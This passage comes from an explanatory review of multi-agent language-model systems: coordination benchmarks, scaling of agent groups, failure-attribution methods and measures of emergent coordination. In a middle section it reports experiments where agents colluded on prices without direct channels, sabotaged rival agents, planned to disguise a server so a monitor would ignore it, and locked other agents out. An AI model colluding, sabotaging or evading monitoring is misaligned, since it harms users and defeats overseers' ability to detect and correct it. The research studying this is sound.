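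The kinds of error also changed. Agents sometimes left out a fact or relationship they had established earlier, which is close to what happened to the remark about Belford's monthly figure. Single agents did this at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, independent agents at 24.1%, and agents under a central coordinator at 8.3%. Groups also had failures that a single agent cannot have, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. The rate of these was 1.8% under a coordinator, 3.2% in peer-to-peer groups and 12.4% in hybrids. A coordinator that catches omissions may leave a person fewer errors to find, but finding the coordination failures that were most frequent in hybrids requires reading at least two agents' records.

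The full regression has a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373, so it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler formula based only on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the coordination measures and other added terms improved the prediction very little. The researchers also gave each coordination measure one value per arrangement and used it for all six benchmarks, so the regression cannot easily separate the effect of redundancy, for example, from the effect of anything else that differs between arrangements.

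The formula was better at ranking arrangements. It identified the best one for 87% of configurations that weren't used to fit it, compared with 54% for a formula based on the model's capability alone and 20% for random choice. But for each of the three newer models, it wrongly predicted that a hybrid would do best on BrowseComp-Plus. A developer could use the formula as a rough guide to which design to try first, but it doesn't explain why a particular run failed.

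### Forty-five agents searching for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a larger group with much less direction. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

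In the runs with Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core directories, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside those directories.

| Search | Flaws | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agents, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 | 102,000 |
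| Coordinating agents, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | 4.9 | 203,000 |
| Independent agents, core directories | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 | 310,000 |

The coordinating agents were about three times as efficient over all the code, but only about one and a half times as efficient within the core directories. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable there. The coordinating agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens they would have found about 32 in the core directories, compared with 21 for the other method. With one run of each method, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

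Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from being free to search where flaws were easier to find. Coordination may also have helped within the core directories, because the 27 million tokens include those the group spent elsewhere. If the group spent half its tokens outside the core directories, its rate inside them would still be 9.9 per million. A better comparison would let 45 agents search all the code without a forum. If they also found about 266 flaws, the forum would have added little.

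The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws. The independent agents found nine that the larger group missed, so a developer might reasonably use both methods. The choice of model also made a large difference, as a coordinating group of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

Anthropic reports that the coordinating agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. This may have helped them, but it also meant that the original prompt no longer described how they divided the work. Anyone who wanted to know would have had to read the forum and the transcripts.

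### Merged changes, shared code and identical choices

Agents searching for flaws depend little on one another, since one agent's missed flaw does not spoil another's work. Anthropic also studied a task in which agents depend more on each other, giving groups 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. It tested five models and groups of 10 to 80 agents. Some groups were only told to form teams, some were assigned roles, and some had an agent acting as chief executive. These instructions made little difference, and the games were all bad.

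Anthropic measured coordination in two ways. The first was the share of proposed code changes that the agents merged into the main version. The second was "code sharing", the extent to which agents worked on files that others had also written. For one agent and one file, this is the proportion of the file written by other agents. Anthropic then averages over files, giving more weight to those in which the agent wrote a larger share. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score would be

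(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively. Many of these conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

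The merge rate alone would have made Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview look much better at working together than they were. How agents divide the files could also matter to people reading the code. If each file has one main author, a person may be able to study it using that agent's transcript, much as Simon suggested for systems with weakly connected parts. With Sonnet 5, a reader might have to follow several agents' work to explain one file. Better coordination could therefore make the code harder to understand, though Anthropic did not test this.

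Agents running the same model also tended to make the same choices. When 30 agents started an early version of the game experiment at once, 18 created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

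Additional attempts contribute less when agents make the same choices. If each agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem, three independent attempts have a 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% chance of producing at least one solution. If all three agents make the same choices, the chance stays at 30%.

Similar behaviour could make individual agents easier to predict, because a person who has watched one knows roughly what the others will do. Their combined effect may still surprise people. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for access about 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each program would have been easy to explain, but an observer could not have foreseen the result without knowing how many agents were running one.

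### Agents with different facts or goals

Dividing information among agents can also make a group worse than one agent that has all of it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private information that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

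These agents had to trust a colleague who disagreed with the group. In a companion experiment, they instead had to notice that one of four sources was lying. As that source lied more often, Mythos 5 remained correct about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that simply making agents more or less trusting would improve one result and worsen the other.

Two further experiments show that someone who reads only messages or status reports can miss how agents interact. In a pricing game, Anthropic told between three and eight agents to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny. Someone monitoring only messages would have seen no sign of this, although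 the prices were visible.

In the other experiment, three agents had to rewrite the same server program, each in a different language, without knowing about the others. They began to sabotage one another. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust server identify itself as "typescript" so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. That label would also have misled a person checking the server, though the agent stated its plan in its reasoning text.

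Across 120 trials per model in this experiment, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, whereas most of the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or remained unresolved. But the more capable models did not always behave better, because agents using Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 sometimes locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

### From ten agents to a hundred

The newsletter Understanding AI describes tests of larger groups of agents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Going from one agent to 10 brought the biggest improvement, and the gains beyond that were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the main benefit of the larger group was speed.

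Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how much additional agents speed up work. He uses a model from economics in which λ measures how easily people can share a task without hindering one another. In its usual form, *N* workers are *N*<sup>λ</sup> times as fast as one. If λ is 1, ten workers finish in a tenth of the time. For groups using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7, which he considers similar to estimates for human teams.

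| Agents | Speed compared with one agent | Total agent-time for the same task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 to 5.0 times | 2.0 to 3.2 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 4.0 to 10 times |

The last column divides the number of agents by the speed, which also gives a rough idea of the effect on a human reader. If every agent writes at a constant rate, 100 agents produce four to ten times as much text as one agent would for the same task, in a tenth to a twenty-fifth of the time. Someone trying to follow the work as it happened would have 100 times as much to read per hour.

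Ord's estimate may not apply to every task. Additional agents can make results worse, as they did on PlanCraft, and *N*<sup>λ</sup> cannot represent this when λ is positive. Agents could also get better at dividing work. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for exchanging messages.

Whether teams of agents can do more than save time is still an open question. Understanding AI reports on a paper, released on 17 September 2026, in which researchers from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, compared several kinds of team with single agents. The teams scored higher on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. The teams also completed one task that the single agent never finished. Their advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their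 progress.

These results are evidence against the view that a single agent would always catch up eventually, but they come from only a few tasks, and from tests with ample resources rather than matched budgets. The comparison of 12 agent-hours showed that a team can beat one long run without beating the best of several separate attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI gave multi-agent work less than 10% of the credit for the company's Navier–Stokes result.

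### What the experiments did not ask people to do

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Anthropic tested what people understood. Kim and colleagues excluded measures that required subjective human judgement, and Anthropic counted flaws, merged changes and agents' decisions. Neither asked people to predict what a group of agents would do, explain a result or repair a fault.

Kim and colleagues' transcripts could support such a test. Single agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs overall and took 7.2 turns on average. Groups with a central coordinator had nearly the same success rate, 46.3%, but took 27.7 turns, and hybrids succeeded in 45.2% of runs and took 44.3 turns. Researchers could give people the same amount of time with failed runs of each kind and ask them to explain what went wrong. If people explained fewer of the group failures, adding agents would have made the systems harder to understand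 without making them more capable.

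## Tests of tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Measures of error amplification compare how often groups and single agents fail, but they do not show what went wrong in a particular run. Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. Researchers have mostly given this task to language models and compared their answers with labels from human experts. If models became good at it, a person with limited time would know which part of a long run to read first.

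### Two definitions of the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup> be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected. The mistake is decisive if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>) = 0. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

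*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the one at which failure becomes inevitable. This is the smallest *t* for which every feasible continuation of steps 1 to *t* fails.

A log of the planner's run shows how the two definitions can differ. Suppose the lead agent has also told the checker this time to confirm that every figure covers a full year. Both definitions assume that agents act one at a time, so the log lists the three searches in order, although they happened at the same time.

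| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step have fixed the answer? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead agent | Asks for the full-year rise in each town | No mistake to correct | Yes |
| 2 | Arden searcher | Returns 12% | No mistake to correct | Yes |
| 3 | Corley searcher | Returns 9% | No mistake to correct | Yes |
| 4 | Belford searcher | Returns 31% without saying that it compares single months | Yes | Yes, if the lead agent or the checker notices |
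| 5 | Lead agent | Ranks Belford first and drafts the answer | Yes | Yes, if the checker rejects the draft |
| 6 | Checker | Approves the draft, which goes to the planner | Yes | No |

Correcting step 4, 5 or 6 would have produced the right answer, so Zhang and colleagues' definition selects the earliest, step 4, and the Belford searcher. Chen and colleagues' definition selects step 6 and the checker, because the checker could still have rejected the draft. A developer might respond to the first result by requiring searchers to state the period of each figure, and to the second by improving the checker.

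The second result also depends on the checker's job, because Chen and colleagues blame a later verifier only if it was responsible for catching the mistake. If the checker had been told only to confirm that the figures appeared in the sources, and every agent had acted the same way, the decisive step would move back to step 5 or step 4, depending on whether the lead agent was supposed to ask about periods.

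Both definitions leave room for interpretation. Zhang and colleagues say that after a correction, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that every later action becomes correct, then correcting any early mistake leads to success, even a mistake that another agent had already fixed, and the decisive error would be the first mistake. The definition is more useful if the later agents only react to the correction as they normally would.

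Chen and colleagues' definition has the opposite problem. A language model might recover by chance at almost any point, so failure would rarely be inevitable before the final answer. Their rule about responsibility avoids this, but the person labelling the run must then decide what each agent should have checked.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. The systems tried to answer practical questions that required web research and other tools. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their logs average about nine steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team with an orchestrator. It supplied 58 of the 184 logs, and these average about 52 steps.

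Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, explained the mistake, and recorded whether they were certain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and reviewed one another's labels. This took about 84 hours, or just under half an hour per log. Sometimes an expert had to visit the same websites as an agent to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

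Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the experts disagreed about some of these before discussing them. Each log initially went to only one expert, so the process does not measure how often two experts would independently choose the same step across the whole benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the agent and the step:

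- all at once, where the model reads the whole log before answering
- step by step, where it reads one more step at a time and stops when it finds a mistake
- binary search, where it decides which half of the log contains the mistake and repeats this with the chosen half

The table gives the average accuracy over short and long logs, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

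| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Different methods achieved the best accuracy for the agent (53.5%) and for the step (14.2%). Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o identify the agent, but with this method it chose the step less accurately than random choice. Even the best method for finding the step was only 2.6 percentage points better than random choice.

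The methods came close to the labelled step more often than they found it exactly. On the long logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps in 43.1% of cases, which could save a developer some reading. But on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

The methods were also better at finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure in Magentic-One. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve first, even if many of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

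### What full transcripts add

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote, but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such logs. In the planner's run, for example, such a log would show that the checker approved the draft, but not what the lead agent had asked it to check.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs. Each includes the agents' inputs and outputs, a description of the system and the software needed to run it again. The runs come from Magentic-One, SWE-Agent and an automatically assembled team. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, but the benchmark treats its planning and tool-using components separately.

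Three experts labelled the runs. Before they discussed uncertain cases, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chen and colleagues say the experts divided the runs among themselves in this round, so the scores may cover only some of the runs. Even so, given these scores, some of a program's apparent mistakes could be cases where experts would disagree.

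Chen and colleagues removed parts of the additional information to measure its value. The diagnosing program was an agent, also based on GPT-4o, that could list all the outputs and open individual steps.

| Available information | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No system description | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The full record raised accuracy in identifying the step by 13 percentage points, a relative increase of 76%. This is evidence that a better record can make a system easier to diagnose without changing its agents. But the program still chose the wrong step in most runs, so missing information was only part of the difficulty.

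In Magentic-One, the program found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning mistakes may become visible only after later work fails, whereas late mistakes tend to leave clearer evidence nearby.

They also tested whether rerunning a system would help find the mistake. The program proposed up to three explanations, each with the output it expected if the suspected mistake had not happened. It replayed the run up to the suspected step, changed the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and observed the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven runs out of 220.

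### Following errors through a run

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, try to reconstruct how an error spreads through a run. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model lists the steps that look wrong, including minor ones, and gives its reasons.
2. It links step *p* to a later step *q* if it judges that *q* would not have happened without *p*, and that *p* was enough to bring *q* about.
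3. It uses these links to propose a decisive error.
4. A second model writes a corrected version of the log and predicts the outcome if only the first *i* steps were corrected.
5. The method calculates how similar each predicted outcome is to the correct answer. If this similarity is *S*(*i*), the contribution of step *i* is *S*(*i*) − *S*(*i* − 1).
6. The method follows the links backward and forward from the proposed error, as long as it finds steps with positive contributions. The model then chooses the decisive error from this smaller set.

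In one run, the agents had to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant invented a solution at step 12. Wang and colleagues judged that correcting step 8 or step 9 alone would not have been enough. When several errors contribute to a failure, they define the decisive error as the one whose correction would reduce the failure most, which here is the one at step 12.

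Averaged over six models, DCFA found the labelled step in 44.8% of the short Who&When logs and 20.7% of the long ones. The best earlier method in the comparison found it in 32.3% and 16.7%. DCFA requires the correct answer to the original question, so a developer testing a system on known questions could use it, but the planner could not. It also never reruns the agents, so its predictions of what would have happened come from a model and are not tested.

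A later comparison makes DCFA's advantage less certain. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested DCFA with two newer models, and it found the right step in 37.5% and 36.4% of all the Who&When logs. This is close to Wang and colleagues' results, which average about 37% when each log has equal weight. The competing methods did much better than before. A2P, for example, averaged 21% on the short logs in Wang and colleagues' tests but scored 45% and 50% in the new tests. Luo and colleagues developed a rival method, so their choices could have put DCFA at a disadvantage, but its accuracy hardly changed. Much of DCFA's original lead may have come from the other methods' weaker performance with the older models.

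### Newer models and longer runs

The table shows how often each combination of model and method found the labelled step in Who&When. The tests differ in their prompts and possibly in how they count steps, so small gaps between their results mean little.

| Model | Method | Short logs | Long logs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 26% | 7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Step by step | 28% | 14% | Wang and colleagues |
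| GPT-5 | DCFA | 48% | 24% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | All at once | 40% | 3% | Luo and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | CoLFA | 52% | 33% | Luo and colleagues |

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five other recent commercial models by prompting alone. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short logs and 25% to 39% of long ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and 25%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and 36%. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs, more than twice as often as it found the right step.

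Attribution has therefore improved since GPT-4o, but a newer model is not always better. Claude Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39% of the long logs, slightly more than Opus 5. The percentages fit a test on only 28 long logs, in which case the two models differed by one log.

How a model receives the log can matter more than which recent model is used. CoLFA starts with the final result and works backward to find earlier steps that assigned the work or contain the same distinctive numbers, names or quoted text. It then gives the model detailed records of these steps and a short overview of the whole run. With this method, the small model GLM-5.3-Flash found the right step in 46.7% of all the Who&When logs, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5 (46.2%).

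All these newer models were diagnosing older systems, since the agents in the short logs used GPT-4o. Better scores on Who&When therefore do not show that diagnosis is keeping pace with the systems developers build now. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its labels.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,140 failed runs that people labelled. In the median run, 48 steps follow the decisive one, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 do. The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of runs. A method the researchers designed for the benchmark found it in 24.1%, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

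Luo and colleagues obtained similar results on the same benchmark, 21.8% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 23.6% with GLM-5.3-Flash. CoLFA's answer was within five steps of the label in 33% and 36% of runs respectively. A person who read the predicted step and the five steps on either side would miss the decisive step in about two-thirds of runs.

### Kinds of failure

Knowing where a run failed does not tell a developer what kind of problem to fix. Cemri and co-authors (2025) proposed a taxonomy of 14 failure modes for this purpose. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of research on multi-agent systems, describe its three main groups:

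- problems in the specification or design of the system
- misalignment between agents
- failures to verify the work or end the task properly

The planner's wrong answer could belong to any of these groups, because the developer did not require searchers to state the period of each figure, the Belford searcher left the period out of its message, and the checker approved the result. Choosing a group takes much the same judgement as choosing a decisive step, and the label may reflect the repair someone prefers as much as it reflects the cause.

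Qi and colleagues describe other taxonomies, including one that separates errors in reasoning, execution and planning, and another that classifies failures by whether the root cause lies in an agent, the workflow or the platform that runs it. They conclude that the field has no widely accepted classification, which makes it difficult to compare studies or reuse their data.

### Several causes and random reruns

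A run can contain several decisive errors, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. The planner's log has three. Labeling each run with only its earliest decisive error makes scoring easy, but a program that names step 5 or step 6 gets no credit, even though correcting either error would also have made the run succeed.

A single correction may also not be enough. Suppose that, in addition to the Belford searcher's error, the Corley searcher had wrongly reported a rise of 25%. Correcting only Belford's figure would put Corley first, and correcting only Corley's would leave Belford first. Neither correction alone would put Arden first, so neither search is decisive by Zhang and colleagues' definition, even though both searchers made serious mistakes.

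Some researchers have started to use labels that can record more than one mistake per failure. *ASCon* (2026) requires a program to identify a set of faulty agents, along with the steps where each one failed and the kinds of failure. This gives a fuller account of what went wrong, but people may find it harder to agree on a complete set of mistakes than on a single one.

To test whether a step caused a failure, researchers need to run the system many times both with and without a correction to that step, then compare the success rates. Repetition is necessary because language models can respond differently to the same input. Suppose a run succeeds 30% of the time without changes and 60% of the time with the correction. The correction doubles the success rate, yet a single corrected run would still fail 40% of the time and make the step look unimportant. A single success would also be weak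 evidence, because the system might have succeeded without the correction.

Chen and colleagues limit their reruns to three steps after the correction, partly because longer reruns pick up more random variation. They also found that many failures come from problems in a system's design, so even a good correction may not lead to success. Their reruns can show that an agent's immediate behaviour improves, but they do not establish that the original mistake caused the final failure.

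### Labels made with hindsight

The people who label a run know that it failed, so they may see an obvious mistake in an action that was reasonable given what the agent knew. For instance, if no official figures for Belford had been available, using a newspaper would have been sensible, and the only mistake would have been leaving out the period.

Luo and colleagues tell the diagnosing model to judge each action by the agent's instructions and the information available at that step. However, they score its answers against labels from people who could see the whole run. If a label is wrong, a diagnosing model that correctly followed its own instructions would be marked wrong.

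Researchers could test the effect of hindsight by showing experts each log only up to a certain step, without revealing the outcome. If they identified the same mistakes as experts who saw the full log, hindsight would be a minor problem. The test should also include successful runs. Who&When contains only failures, so researchers cannot use it to measure how often people or programs would find a "decisive" mistake in a run that went well.

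### A correct location without an explanation

Some programs can find the right step without giving a reason. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes one that calculates an error score for each step and generates no text. In Zhu's comparison, it was more accurate than the methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

Zheng and colleagues obtained a similar result with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to recognise decisive steps from a language model's numerical internal states. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the probe found the right step in 48% of the short logs, compared with at most 14% when they asked the model directly. A developer could use the probe to decide where to start reading, but she could not learn from its score what was wrong with the step.

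Even when a program gives a reason, the usual measures don't count it. The labels in Who&When include the experts' explanations, but Zhang and colleagues score only the agent and the step. A program that chose step 4 in the planner's log and gave the reason "newspapers are unreliable" would get full marks, although the newspaper's figure was accurate and the problem was that it covered the wrong period. Another program might choose step 5 and explain that the lead agent had compared a monthly figure with two annual ones. It would get no marks for the step, but its answer would be much more useful to someone repairing the system.

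Qi and colleagues criticise the field for measuring how accurately methods locate failures without testing whether the results help anyone repair them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this for CoLFA. Researchers could test it by giving some developers only the correct step, others the step and an explanation, and others just the log. If developers given only the step repaired as many failures as those also given the explanation, and their repairs worked equally well on new tasks, then developers would mainly need to know where the failure occurred.

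## Studies of messages, routing and internal states

Failure attribution starts with the log of a failed run. Researchers also use four kinds of record to study how groups of agents work when nothing in particular has failed. The table shows what each kind would contain in the planner's case.

| Record | What it would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | The lead agent created three searchers and later called the checker | Why the lead agent ranked Belford first |
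| Messages | The Belford searcher returned 31% and a link | The searcher's remark that the figure compared single months |
| Private text | The remark | Whether the remark affected anything the searcher did |
| Internal states | The numbers from which the model calculated each word | An explanation in words |

A user normally sees little of this. The company that runs the agents can usually read the first three records, but only someone with access to the model itself can read its internal states.

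### Frequent use and real influence

A record of calls shows which agent an orchestrator uses most. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (Ghosh, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that agent is also the most important one. Its method, INFORM, analyses an orchestrator that is a small trained network and does not write out a plan. The orchestrator coordinates ten language models, which the paper calls experts. These are versions of LLaMA 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 of about the same size, with different settings for how random their output is.

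The analysis works as follows:

1. Each expert writes the first 30 tokens of an answer, and another network turns expert *i*'s text into a list of numbers, *h*<sub>*i*</sub>.
2. The orchestrator calculates a matrix *C*, in which *C*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the weight it gives to passing the work from expert *i* to expert *j*.
3. INFORM adds up the weight that each expert receives from the others, *u*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *C*<sub>*ij*</sub>. The paper calls this relational importance.
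4. INFORM calculates how much the orchestrator's probability of choosing an expert would change if that expert's text were slightly different. This is the size of the gradient of log *P*(*E*<sub>*i*</sub>) with respect to *h*<sub>*i*</sub>, which the paper calls intrinsic importance.

Suppose expert A gives 80% of its weight to B and 20% to C, B gives 30% to A and 70% to C, and C gives 10% to A and 90% to B. B receives a total of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, compared with 0.9 for C and 0.4 for A. But if the orchestrator would choose B regardless of what B wrote, B's intrinsic importance is close to zero.

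Both numbers describe the orchestrator's choices. An expert with high intrinsic importance strongly affects which expert the orchestrator picks, but its answers may be no better than the others'. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the numbers identify experts the system depends on by removing one expert at a time and measuring how much the routing changed. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

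| Benchmark | Task | Rank correlation between the two kinds of importance | Routing change without the expert of highest intrinsic importance | Routing change without the most heavily used expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 0.15 to 0.65 | 2.37 | 1.40 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0.38 to 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.11 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

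The correlations cover five stages of training on each benchmark. All 15 were positive, but only one was statistically significant. With ten experts, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so these tests could easily miss a moderate relationship. The results support the conclusion that how often an expert is used is an unreliable guide to its influence, though it may still give some indication.

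According to the abstract, removing intrinsically important experts disrupts the routing more than removing frequently used ones. This is clear only on GSM8K. The difference on MMLU could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27), and on HumanEval removing the frequently used experts was more disruptive.

Removing the expert with the highest intrinsic importance also reduced accuracy, by 5.8 percentage points on MMLU and 3.4 on HumanEval. For GSM8K, the paper reports a fall of 2.3 points to 70.9%, but elsewhere it gives the trained orchestrator's score as 94.0%, which would make the fall 23.1 points. The paper compares the effects of removing this expert and removing frequently used experts only on routing, so it does not show which removal reduces accuracy more.

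Use and influence can differ for several reasons. Ghosh and colleagues describe programming runs in which one expert writes a complete, correct function and the orchestrator then repeatedly calls another that only adds comments. The second expert appears in the log more often but contributes nothing to the result. An expert may also have little influence because another would have done the same work. Conversely, an expert that the orchestrator rarely calls may have a large influence when it goes first, since every later expert builds on its text. In the planner's system, the lead agent calls the checker for every question, but removing the checker would not have changed the answer about Belford.

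The measure may also account for part of the difference. In the simplest case, the gradient of log *P* is (1 − *P*) times the gradient of the score from which the orchestrator calculates *P*. If two experts' texts affect their scores equally, but the orchestrator chooses the first expert with probability 0.95 and the second with 0.5, the first will appear one-tenth as important. The paper's formula uses log *P*, but the paper also describes taking gradients of the scores themselves, which would avoid this problem.

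On HumanEval, the trained orchestrator averaged 1.44 calls per problem and solved 87.1%. MetaGPT, which follows a fixed procedure, called five roles every time and solved 85.9%. The orchestrator's record is therefore shorter. But anyone can learn MetaGPT's order of work from its instructions, whereas calculating intrinsic importance requires access to the orchestrator's internals. People without that access can still change the question and see how the routing changes. On GSM8K, for example, removing the numbers from a question changed the routing more than shuffling its sentences did.

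### Whether a group is more than its members

Routing records show which agents an orchestrator calls, but not whether the agents' behaviour is coordinated. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for coordination in agents' decisions, using a method that divides information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts.

In a hypothetical example, a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on whenever the two switches are in different positions. Every combination of positions is equally likely. Two agents send reports to someone who cannot see the light. That person needs one bit of information to determine whether it is on.

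| What the agents report | A's report alone | B's report alone | Both reports | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say whether the light is on | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Only A says whether the light is on | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to A |
| Each gives the position of one switch | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

In the last case, a person who studied each agent separately would conclude that neither knew anything about the light.

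In general, let *I*(*A*; *Y*) be the information that A provides about an outcome *Y*. If *R* is the redundant part, *U*<sub>*A*</sub> and *U*<sub>*B*</sub> the unique parts and *S* the synergy, then

- *I*(*A*; *Y*) = *R* + *U*<sub>*A*</sub>
- *I*(*B*; *Y*) = *R* + *U*<sub>*B*</sub>
- *I*(*A*, *B*; *Y*) = *R* + *U*<sub>*A*</sub> + *U*<sub>*B*</sub> + *S*.

Information decomposition gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers also have to choose a definition of redundancy. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They acknowledge that the competing definitions of redundancy have partly incompatible aims, and that the theory does not specify what counts as a part, an outcome or a time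 step.

Riedl tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents on a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their numbers by 20, the total falls by 200 and may well end up too low. The group does better if some agents make large changes and others small ones.

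One of the tests asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do. The score is

*I*(*V*<sub>*t*</sub>; *V*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>*k*,*t*</sub>; *V*<sub>*t*+1</sub>),

where *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is the group's error in round *t* and *X*<sub>*k*,*t*</sub> is agent *k*'s guess, measured from an equal share of the target.

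Agents can get a positive score without responding to one another. Suppose ten agents act independently, and each agent's guesses are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9 between one guess and the next. The group's error would then carry 1.20 bits about its next error, while the ten guesses would carry 0.06 bits each, or 0.61 in total, so the score would be +0.59. The result therefore depends on comparing real scores with scores from shuffled records. One of Riedl's shuffles shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks any alignment between agents.

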